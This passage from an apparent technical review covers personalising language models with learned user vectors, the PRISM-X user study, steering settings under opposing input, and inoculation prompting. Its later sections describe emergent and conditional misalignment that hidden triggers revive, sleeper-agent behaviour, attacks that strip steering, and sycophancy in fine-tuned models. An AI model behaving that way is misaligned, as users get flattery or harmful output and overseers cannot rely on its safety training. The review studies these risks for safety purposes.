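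Accuracy is modest so far. With two past interactions, the model picked the response that suited the user 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The baselines reached 51 percent with 16 interactions. The users are also partly artificial because the forum posts in the data are anonymous. The program builds each user's history from posts with similar preferences, which can come from different people. Real histories are likely to be less consistent.

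### New users, changing preferences and personal data

On his first visit, Ben has no history, so P-RLHF uses the generic user embedding and anything he has written about himself. LatentPersonal could use the average numbers, which did slightly better than a LoRA without user numbers in the swap experiment. The survey results suggest keeping a default like these for a while, because a vector fitted to a single answer predicted much less than a group average did. Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, but an operator using P-RLHF could later hold the shared components fixed and fit only Ben's ten weights, much as Li, Peris and colleagues fitted 16 numbers for each new person.

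Updating a user's numbers takes less time with a history encoder than with gradient training. LatentPersonal computed them in 0.02 seconds from one exchange and 0.07 seconds from eight, compared with about 0.37 seconds for gradient training of a LoRA. Persona-Plug took about 0.001 seconds.

A fast encoder can still adapt poorly when a user's preferences change. LatentPersonal gives every exchange the same weight. If Ben has asked for careful answers in 12 exchanges and then wants blunt ones in the next four, three quarters of the average still comes from his old preference. Persona-Plug's weights depend on the question, so an old exchange on the same subject could count for more than a recent one on a different subject. An operator could drop old exchanges or give them less weight, but that would leave fewer examples to draw on. With P-RLHF, a user's vectors stay the same until the next training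 run. Chen and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

The opinion clusters also raise a privacy concern, because the vectors reflected party, race and education although the program had fitted them to opinions alone. Someone who had Ben's vector and could compare it with vectors from people whose details they knew could probably guess his party more often than chance. An operator should therefore treat a stored vector as personal data, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

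Smaller vectors should reveal less about a user. Ten weights can't hold the text of a conversation, and LatentPersonal's penalty is designed to discard details of individual exchanges. But Chen and colleagues introduced the penalty to improve the answers and didn't measure what an attacker could recover from the remaining numbers. In P-RLHF, personal information could also end up in the language model's own weights, because they are trained on every user's comparisons. Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether one user could extract another's preferences or descriptions.

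## Do learned user vectors help real people?

Most of the evidence for learned user vectors comes from simulated users and AI judges. A simulated user can have fixed tastes, apply them without mistakes and supply thousands of comparisons, which real people don't do. A method could therefore do well in these tests without helping real users.

### How much there is to gain

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the SteerLM group) point out that personalisation can't add more than the gap between how well a model trained on everyone's choices already predicts a user and how consistently that user chooses. They think human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so tests with them exaggerate how much personalisation can help real people.

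They compared eight methods on three datasets, which differ in how much the users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagrees | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposing tastes | 100% | 51 to 59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models that stand in for people | 87% | 33 to 93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators of Reddit summaries | 49% | 81 to 87% |

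The methods were tested only on predicting which of two responses a user preferred, not on writing replies. The most accurate on all three datasets was a reward model with a learned vector for each user, trained with the same two-part loss as P-RLHF. It beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6 percent. When users strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36 percent. However, on the summary dataset, the only one with human choices, nearly every method did about equally well, including the one that ignored who the user was.

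Another method put the user's identifier in the prompt as ordinary text. On P-SOUPS, it failed to learn the users' preferences even with more training data. The model apparently needed trainable vectors to connect an identifier with a user's preferences.

Averages can also hide poor results for unusual users. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The reward model trained on pooled choices failed to recover this user's preferences, the user vectors recovered them partly, and a separate model recovered them. Sharing parameters between users may work best for users who resemble others.

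Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned a copy of it for each user. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the copies predicted preferences better but did up to 20 percent worse on tests of safety and reasoning. On the summaries, little changed. Each copy had its own fine-tuned weights, so the result may not apply to user vectors, but a developer who trains on personal preferences should still retest safety afterwards.

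### The PRISM-X experiment

PRISM-X put the question to the people whose preferences had trained the vectors. Participants in the original PRISM study had rated replies from 21 language models in 2023, giving about 46 ratings each. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, born in 52 countries, to talk to four models:

- **The base model** was Llama 3.1 8B in its standard chat version, with no information about the user.
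- **The pooled model** was the same Llama after DPO on all the PRISM ratings, with no record of who gave which rating.
- **The user-vector model** was the same Llama after P-RLHF training on the same ratings. Each user had a soft prompt of ten vectors, mixed from ten shared components.
- **The prompted model** had a description of the user in its system prompt and no training on PRISM. Each participant got one of four versions, which combined an 8-billion or 70-billion-parameter Llama with either demographic facts alone or those facts plus the user's own statement of preferences and a profile written by GPT-4o.

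Participants didn't know which model was which. They wrote an opening message, saw four replies and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription. Each person did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. The original study didn't include the wellbeing topic.

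| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-vector | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The payments were hypothetical, but ranking the models by payment gave the same order as ranking them by rating. The two fine-tuned models also kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a kind of conversation that wasn't in the training data.

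Participants also rated, out of 100, how likely it was that each model had information about their preferences. They gave the base model, which had none, about 52, and the prompted model, whose prompt included their details, about 4 points less. In 79 percent of trials, the opening reply they liked most was also the one that felt most personal. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence that a model is using information about the user.

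### What the vectors add

Comparison with the pooled model comes closest to isolating what the user vectors contribute. The pooled model had the same starting weights, data and training settings, but it had no user vectors and used the ordinary DPO loss.

Participants rated the user-vector model 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on the 100-point scale. Few users would notice a difference of this size, because one person's ratings typically varied by around 22 points between conversations, even after allowing for the model and the type of conversation. The rankings showed no clear gain. In trials without technical faults, the estimated chance that a participant ranked the user-vector model above the pooled one was 51 percent, with a confidence interval from 49 to 53 percent.

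Even this small gain depends on how the analysis treats technical faults. In 6.7 percent of conversations, a participant got an error message in place of a reply, for example because no GPU was free. The pooled model had more of these GPU errors than the others, and a failed first reply lowered a rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues report the ratings under several treatments of the errors, and subtraction gives the gain under each:

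| Treatment | User-vector over base | Pooled over base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the errors | 6.30 | 2.26 | 4.0 |
| Adjust for first-reply and later errors separately (main analysis) | 5.78 | 4.33 | 1.5 |
| Leave out conversations with an error | 6.23 | 5.33 | 0.9 |
| Leave out trials in which any model had an error | 6.23 | 5.55 | 0.7 |
| Leave out participants who saw any error | 6.20 | 5.79 | 0.4 |
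| Main analysis, adjusted for response length | 3.26 | 2.54 | 0.7 |

In the main analysis, the 1.46-point gain has a standard error of 0.68. If the other rows have similar uncertainty, the gains below 1 are indistinguishable from zero. Excluding the faulty conversations seems fairest, since server load is unrelated to how a model was trained. The evidence for the vectors is somewhat stronger in first choices. Even without the trials with errors, the odds of being chosen over the base model were 1.44 for the user-vector model and 1.29 for the pooled one.

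The two fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, both fine-tuned models had 1.19 times the base model's odds of being ranked best. Kirk and colleagues interpret the user-vector model's remaining lead over the base model as a sign that individual vectors help in ways beyond length. But the pooled model also kept a lead in rankings and ratings, so the shared training could account for much of the user-vector model's lead. First choices support their interpretation better, because only the user-vector model stayed ahead after the adjustment, with 1.14 times the base model's odds of being chosen, compared with 1.02 for the pooled model.

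A weakness of the adjustment is that it assumes everyone values extra length equally. If Ben's vectors gave him the longer answers he wants, the adjustment would attribute his satisfaction to length and none of it to the vectors.

The most direct test would be to keep the user-vector model's weights fixed and answer Ana using Ben's vectors, then using the generic user embedding. PRISM-X includes neither condition, so we don't know whether participants would have noticed if they had received someone else's vectors. The 1.46 points could reflect what each person's vectors hold, or they could come from the different loss, from having any trained soft prompt in the input, or from chance differences between two training runs. LatentPersonal did pass a swap test, but real users didn't judge the answers.

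The experiment may also understate what user vectors can do. The models were all instructed to keep their answers to around 50 words, and the replies rated in 2023 had a similar limit. This left little room for differences in preferred length, such as Ana's two sentences and Ben's full page, and length is the preference that P-RLHF's vectors learned most clearly in simulation. The ratings were also two years old, although 92 percent of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still held.

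Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason the pooled model did so well. People who ask about different things may also want different kinds of answers, and a model trained on pooled ratings can learn which style suits which question. If most people who ask about drug interactions are as careful as Ben, the pooled model will give him careful answers on that subject without being given his identity.

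### Sycophancy and friendliness

The two fine-tuned models differed from the base and prompted models in more than length. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (here, excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences or acting as a friend), and 0.46 higher for specific, tailored content.

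Among conversations of equal length, participants gave ratings 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the fine-tuned models' increases in each trait suggests that specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of their higher ratings, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, so the true effects could differ, but specificity, the useful trait, probably contributed more than the two worrying traits combined.

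This comparison groups the user-vector and pooled models together, so it doesn't show that the vectors increased sycophancy. The user-vector model did have the highest average sycophancy score, at 3.09. In a turn-by-turn analysis of longer conversations, it scored 0.08 higher than the pooled model after controlling for the user's message and the model's previous reply. This very small difference could also come from the training run rather than the vectors. The sycophancy more likely comes from training both models on ratings that people give straight after reading a reply.

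The turn-by-turn analysis also found that user and model sycophancy reinforced each other. When a user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply was followed by a slightly more sycophantic message from the user. The conversations were short, so the study can't show what happens over months of use. If Ben rates replies higher when they agree with him about his ibuprofen, further training on his ratings could make the model less useful when he is wrong.

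### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographic details, self-description and statement of preferences. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real conversations in one version and after holding its own in the other.

| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant | Kendall's tau with the participant's ranking |
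|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Random choice | 25% | 0 |

When the simulated rankings were combined across all participants, the estimated strengths of the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher in both versions. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the user-vector model, reversing the human order in the comparison that matters most here.

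The simulated users were also strongly influenced by the order in which the models were listed. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as best in 45 percent of trials and the one listed last in 7 percent. Human participants chose those positions 24 and 29 percent of the time. The simulated users wrote polished, agreeable messages and returned to stock topics such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated messages also changed the behavior being tested, because the models were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated with simulated users than with people.

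These findings weaken P-RLHF's earlier results on PRISM, where GPT-4o both simulated the users and judged the responses. GPT-4o may have been somewhat more accurate in that test because it saw each person's past feedback, and P-RLHF's large lead over ordinary DPO may well be real. GPT-4o with a written profile is also a simple simulator, and newer models trained specifically to imitate people might do better.

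### Vectors or a description in the prompt

In PRISM-X, prompted personalisation came last on every measure of preference, partly because the prompted models wrote the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters. After adjustment for length, participants were about as likely to choose or top-rank the prompted model as the base model, though they still rated it 2 points lower.

Model size accounts for another part. Unexpectedly, participants rated the prompted 70-billion-parameter model 6 points lower than the prompted 8-billion-parameter one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the smaller prompted model scored within about a point of the base model, and most of the penalty came from the larger one. The reason isn't clear, but the larger model may have kept more strictly to the 50-word limit.

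The value of a richer profile is also uncertain, because the paper's two estimates are hard to reconcile. The main text gives an average rating of 59 for prompts with a full profile and 52 for prompts with demographics alone, but a regression in the appendix puts the difference at less than one point.

More importantly, the experiment didn't include the pooled model with a description of the user in its prompt. The user-vector model was trained on PRISM ratings and the prompted model wasn't, so the 9.4-point gap between them reflects both that training and the way each model received information about the user. The pooled model, which had no information about the user, beat the prompted one by 7.9 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from training, and adding a written description to the pooled model might close the rest. Kirk and colleagues also note that they used small open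 models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

A written description has practical advantages that the ratings don't measure. Ben can read "wants detailed warnings about medicines", delete it if it is wrong, and paste it into another company's assistant. He can't read his vectors, and they are tied to one model's weights. Nearly all the participants agreed with their old statements, but 47 percent still changed something when given the chance, usually a small detail.

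Learned user vectors take up less of the input than text descriptions of the user. In PRISM-X, ten vectors replaced 175 tokens of demographic description or 581 tokens of full profile. That saving matters to an operator who serves millions of short requests on a small model, but much less in a conversation that already runs to thousands of tokens. The operator also has to pay to train the vectors.

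The stronger argument for vectors is that users don't have to put their preferences into words. Ana may never have noticed that she dislikes hedging, but her choices between answers would reveal it. People seem comfortable supplying this kind of data. PRISM-X participants rated how acceptable they found various sources of information for personalisation, and on average they gave written instructions about 76 out of 100 and ratings of replies about 73. Full chat history got 64, demographics 61, psychological traits 50, and facial expressions or eye movements recorded by a camera 36. These scores cover only where the information comes from, though, not whether the user can inspect the result.

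Preferences learned from users' choices can be expressed in readable text instead of vectors. PLUS, a 2026 method cited by Kirk and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries of users. Kirk and colleagues describe its transfer to PRISM data as strong. Such a summary would keep most of the advantages of a written description.

### Letting people set their own preferences

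Some people can recognise what they want but cannot describe it and do not want to rate dozens of replies. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people chatbots with an adjustable preference setting for everyday tasks such as choosing a present or planning a holiday in Paris. The preferences concerned content. For presents, the setting ran from budget to luxury.

The chatbots used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. For each preference dimension, the researchers collected example responses from the two extremes and used the direction in the activations that separates them as the vector. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the preference, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses it. The chatbots didn't use soft prompts or preference tokens, but a developer could connect the same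 controls to either.

Participants tried three ways of setting the strength. The first was a slider they could move at any time. The second showed them pairs of responses before the conversation and worked out the strength from their choices. The third inferred it during the conversation. If a user sounded dissatisfied and asked for something cheaper, the program moved the setting towards budget and displayed the new value. It took a larger step when the message seemed more dissatisfied.

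Bo and colleagues report that the steered chatbots matched people's underlying preferences better than a chatbot they could influence only by writing prompts. Participants preferred different interfaces, depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and seeing what the system had learned. With 14 participants, the study is too small to show how common each preference is, but it suggests that operators shouldn't assume everyone wants a slider. Ana might like to set bluntness once, while Ben might prefer the chatbot to learn from his complaints, provided he can see the setting and change it back.

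## When other text conflicts with the preference setting

Suppose Ben sets a caution token to its highest level, pastes in twenty forum posts in which weightlifters recommend painkillers to each other in one-line replies, and asks what he should take for his back. The model uses both the token and the posts to predict what comes next, so the posts can weaken the token's effect. The same can happen with a soft prompt, because the attention layers treat its vectors like any other positions in the input. In the Quark experiments, a token for positive text failed more than half the time after a negative opening.

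### Averaging over possible settings

Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with a formula for a model that has learned from unlabelled text. Suppose every text is of some kind $k$, such as careful or blunt. Nothing in the input states the kind, so to predict the next token, $w$, the model has to infer the kind from the text so far, $h$, and average over the possibilities:

$$P(w\mid h)=\sum_{k}P(k\mid h)\,P(w\mid h,k)$$

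The first factor is the probability that the text is of kind $k$, and whoever writes the context controls it. The second is the probability of the next token if the text is of that kind.

Suppose a one-line recommendation comes next with probability 0.1 in careful text and 0.8 in blunt text. If the probability of careful text given the context is 0.9, the probability of the recommendation is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. If the forum posts lower the probability of careful text to 0.3, the probability of the recommendation rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. A model that receives "careful" as a separate input and takes it as given computes $P(w\mid h,\text{careful})$, which is 0.1 with or without the posts.

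A preference token in the ordinary input falls between these two cases. The judges' tags in the training data are sometimes wrong, so the best prediction treats the token as strong but not conclusive evidence. The surrounding text also usually agrees with the tag in training, so a model that relies partly on the text loses little accuracy.

Supplying the setting separately doesn't remove all of the context's influence either, because $h$ is still in the second factor. The forum posts could make a careful answer shorter or slangier.

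### Where the setting sits

A setting's position in the input also affects how well a model follows it. *UltraGen* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025) tested requirements that a program can check, such as including a keyword, staying within a word count or writing in lower case. In two open chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, compliance fell consistently as these requirements moved further from the start of the input.

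One group of researchers suspected that models rarely see requirements in varied positions during training. To fix this, they extracted about 46 requirements from each of several thousand web pages and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama to reconstruct the page from the list. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on responses to other lists, preferring the response that met the most requirements. After training, the model's compliance with a requirement depended much less on where it appeared. When given 50 requirements at once, the trained model met 45 percent of them, compared with 37 percent for the original model.

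These were instructions in ordinary words, and a requirement late in a list of dozens competes with many others. A single preference token that always appears in the same place, in training and in use, might not lose any strength there. The result is still a reason to avoid moving a token to a place where it never appeared in training. SteerLM puts its scores after the user's message, so an operator who moved them to the system prompt would have to test them again.

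### A separate channel

Castillo and colleagues built a model, MANCELLE-3B, that receives the setting outside the text from the start of pretraining. It extends the "good" and "bad" tokens of conditional training to a much larger set of labels. Training works as follows:

1. **Cut and splice.** A program cuts web pages into segments of roughly 256 tokens. At 15 percent of the boundaries, it attaches a continuation from elsewhere in the data. The preceding text is then a poor guide to what comes next, which pushes the model to rely on the labels.
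2. **Label.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal vectors into thousands of features, finds which features are active in each segment. The researchers filtered and grouped 65,536 features into 844 units, each with a short description.
3. **Encode.** A second network, the encoder, reads a list of units that are present in the coming segment and a list of units that are absent.
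4. **Predict.** The main network predicts the segment from the preceding text and the encoder's output. It can attend to that output, but the text can't alter it.

When the model generates text, it predicts the units for each new segment, and the program blends these predictions with the requested setting. Because the predictions depend on the text, opposing text can still affect the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals.

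For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with ordinary pretraining, on about 361,000 conversations in which each reply expresses some concept. In one version, the prompt described the concept in plain words, while in the other it listed up to four SteerLM-style labels, each with a level from 0 to 10. An AI judge then scored from 0 to 2 how clearly replies to ordinary requests expressed a concept. Replies without a setting scored about 0.27.

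The researchers also added input meant to remove the concept while leaving the reply fluent. In the first test, an automated search wrote the opposing text. In the second, a language model trained for the purpose wrote it. The third used learned vectors, which no user could type. Each cell shows the score before and after, followed by the share that remained:

| Test | MANCELLE-3B | Plain words | SteerLM-style labels |
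|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing input | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| Text from an automated search | 1.33 to 1.23 (92%) | 1.66 to 1.41 (85%) | 1.26 to 0.92 (73%) |
| Text from a trained model | 1.38 to 1.33 (96%) | 1.65 to 1.14 (69%) | 1.23 to 1.01 (82%) |
| Learned vectors | 1.30 to 1.06 (81%) | 1.66 to 0.56 (33%) | 1.23 to 0.44 (36%) |

Plain words steered best when no other text conflicted with them. They also scored higher than MANCELLE-3B after the automated search, 1.41 against 1.23, although MANCELLE-3B kept a larger share of its effect. In the other two tests, MANCELLE-3B had the higher score and also kept the larger share.

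The percentages overstate how robust every method is, because a reply with no setting still scores 0.27. Subtracting that baseline from every score leaves 91, 82 and 66 percent in the first test, and 77, 21 and 18 percent in the test with learned vectors. The order barely changes, but in the last test the two settings written into the prompt keep only about a fifth of their effect.

Training a model to follow settings may provide much of the protection against ordinary text. Two stronger open models of about the same size, given plain-word instructions without this training, kept only 26 and 19 percent of their scores after the automated search. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the models differ in other ways. They are also better at following instructions, and the opposing text is itself an instruction.

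### What the comparison leaves open

MANCELLE-3B has a separate channel, but it also differs from the Pythia models in its architecture, pretraining data and spliced documents. Castillo and colleagues therefore also trained 400-million-parameter models on the same data with and without the channel. After the attacks on the input, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the best method on a model of equal size without it scored at most 0.83. However, the smaller models without the channel never learned to follow labels in their prompts. Pretraining a model with the same labels in its ordinary input would show whether the separate channel matters or whether learning the labels during pretraining is enough.

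The comparison between the two Pythia versions was also uneven. The plain-words version received instructions in the same form in training and testing. The SteerLM-style version was trained with labels that described the actual reply. In testing there was no reply yet, so a program picked the four labels whose descriptions best matched the concept. Some of the SteerLM-style version's weakness may come from poorly chosen labels.

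The concepts were mostly topics, such as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". A reply can express such a topic through a few words or a metaphor. Caution about ibuprofen affects which facts the answer includes, and none of these tests measured that kind of effect. The AI judge gave the same concept score as a human annotator 60 percent of the time, and pairs of humans agreed 54 percent, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

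MANCELLE-3B's strength setting would also work poorly as a slider. Its concept score was 0.27 at strength 0, 0.29 at 2, 0.37 at 3 and 1.31 at 6, the highest strength in the test. A user who moved the slider through its first third would see no change. The model also did slightly worse than fine-tuned Pythia on most general benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to repeating the same pretraining data nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

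The protection covers only the input. When Castillo and colleagues altered vectors inside MANCELLE-3B, its concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. In another test, they subtracted a concept's direction from the model's activations, and the model did no better than ordinary steering methods. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent such changes, but anyone who downloads the weights can make them.

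Resistance to later text isn't always desirable in a preference setting. If Ben has set caution to the maximum and then types "just tell me the dose", he may have changed his mind, but a method scores well in these tests if the model ignores a request like his. An operator might want strong resistance to text in pasted documents and very little to the user's own messages. Neither a tag in the prompt nor MANCELLE-3B's channel distinguishes between the two, so the operator's software would have to update the setting when Ben asks for something different.

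### Does tagged behaviour stay behind its tag?

A developer who trains on harmful responses marked "Harmlessness:1" expects them to affect the model only when that tag is present. Inoculation prompting, introduced in two 2025 papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al.; Wichers et al.), depends on a similar expectation. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the request already makes the behaviour likely, training does less to make it the model's default.

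Wichers and colleagues tried this on traits that resemble preference dimensions, using training responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did after ordinary training, but only slightly briefer. In another case, the training prompt drew out a trait so strongly that training pushed the model's default in the opposite direction.

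But the model still learns the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained on insecure computer code, which can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves on unrelated questions. With inoculation, the model behaved well by default. System prompts similar to the training prompt easily brought the misbehaviour back, and even a prompt that only mentioned writing insecure code restored some of it.

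In the experiment closest to tagging, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish, so fish acted as an accidental tag for the bad examples. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to the sea. When three of those questions were reworded with a maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers 1.4 to 8.7 percent of the time. The misalignment was therefore limited to contexts related to the marker, but those contexts were broader than the fish recipes in training, and the model misbehaved in ways unrelated to recipes.

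The effects of larger amounts of bad data could also stay hidden. After training on a mix of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate reached 25 percent when the system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code lowered the rate with that prompt to 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

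Dubiński and colleagues also found that a prompt can bring the behaviour back even if it means the opposite of the training prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name in 31 percent of its answers. With inoculation, it almost never gave the name by default, but it did nearly every time with the training prompt, and often with prompts that were similar to it, meant the opposite, or only shared a few words with it. Results varied widely between training runs. With one related prompt, some models never gave the name and others gave it 90 percent of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts undid it.

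A prompt's wording is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produces. Similarity between internal states predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did.

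Training on the model's own responses helps some models, but not all. With GPT-4.1, it reduced misaligned answers under the exact training prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 percent and eliminated them under the similar and opposite prompts. Including the reasoning behind each response also helped, lowering the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Dubiński and colleagues think these two factors partly explain why Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its own training. Anthropic measured this without the training prompt, so the figure doesn't show how much of the behaviour a similar prompt would bring back.

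Another option is to put the unwanted behaviour in a part that the developer can remove. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA on the bad behaviour alone. They freeze it and keep it attached while a second LoRA learns the main task, then remove the first. In its simplest form, this method left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it kept less of the wanted behaviour. The uncertainty across the nine experiments is too wide to say how much better the method is overall.

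### Training on low-harmlessness examples

The leakage experiments used sentences, topics and formats as markers, so applying their results to preference tokens is an inference. The direct evidence on tokens is more limited. Korbak and colleagues' models, trained on unwanted text preceded by a "bad" token, produced far less of it than models trained on the same text without a tag. This result doesn't show that tagging harmful text is safer than removing it.

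Behaviour leaking from "Harmlessness:1" could also explain why Guo and colleagues' model was so unsafe under "Helpfulness:5" alone, but so could the lack of safety material in the helpfulness data. Retraining without the harmful responses would help separate the two explanations.

Preference tokens have an advantage over inoculation prompts because training covers opposite settings. In the insecure-code experiments, every inoculated example carried the same prompt, so the model got no training on the opposite one. Training with preference tokens pairs "Harmlessness:5" with safe responses many times, so it should be unlikely to trigger harmful ones, even though it differs from "Harmlessness:1" by only one character. Leakage seems more likely with inputs that training didn't cover, such as harmlessness levels 2 to 4, a missing token, or a pasted document that discusses harmlessness scores.

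A newly added special token could be worse than a readable tag in one respect because it has no meaning when training starts. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompting is unreliable if the prompt can't already draw out the behaviour, for example because a safety-trained model refuses. A new token can't draw out any behaviour at first, so the first harmful examples might change the model's default behaviour as well as the token. This is also untested. A developer could avoid the risk by freezing the model's weights and training only the token's vector, as Hewitt and colleagues did. Training a soft prompt on a frozen model also avoids it, but P-RLHF does not, because it trains the weights too.

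If the weights change, the developer should test the finished model with the token missing, set to levels not used in training, and placed in quoted text. The tests should cover subjects that resemble the harmful examples as well as standard safety questions. Later safety training may not solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which behaviour that researchers had deliberately tied to a trigger survived several kinds of safety training.

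It may be better to leave out the harmful examples if no user will be allowed to choose the lowest setting. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the second training stage made the model much more harmful than ordinary DPO did at the lowest setting, and only slightly safer at the highest.
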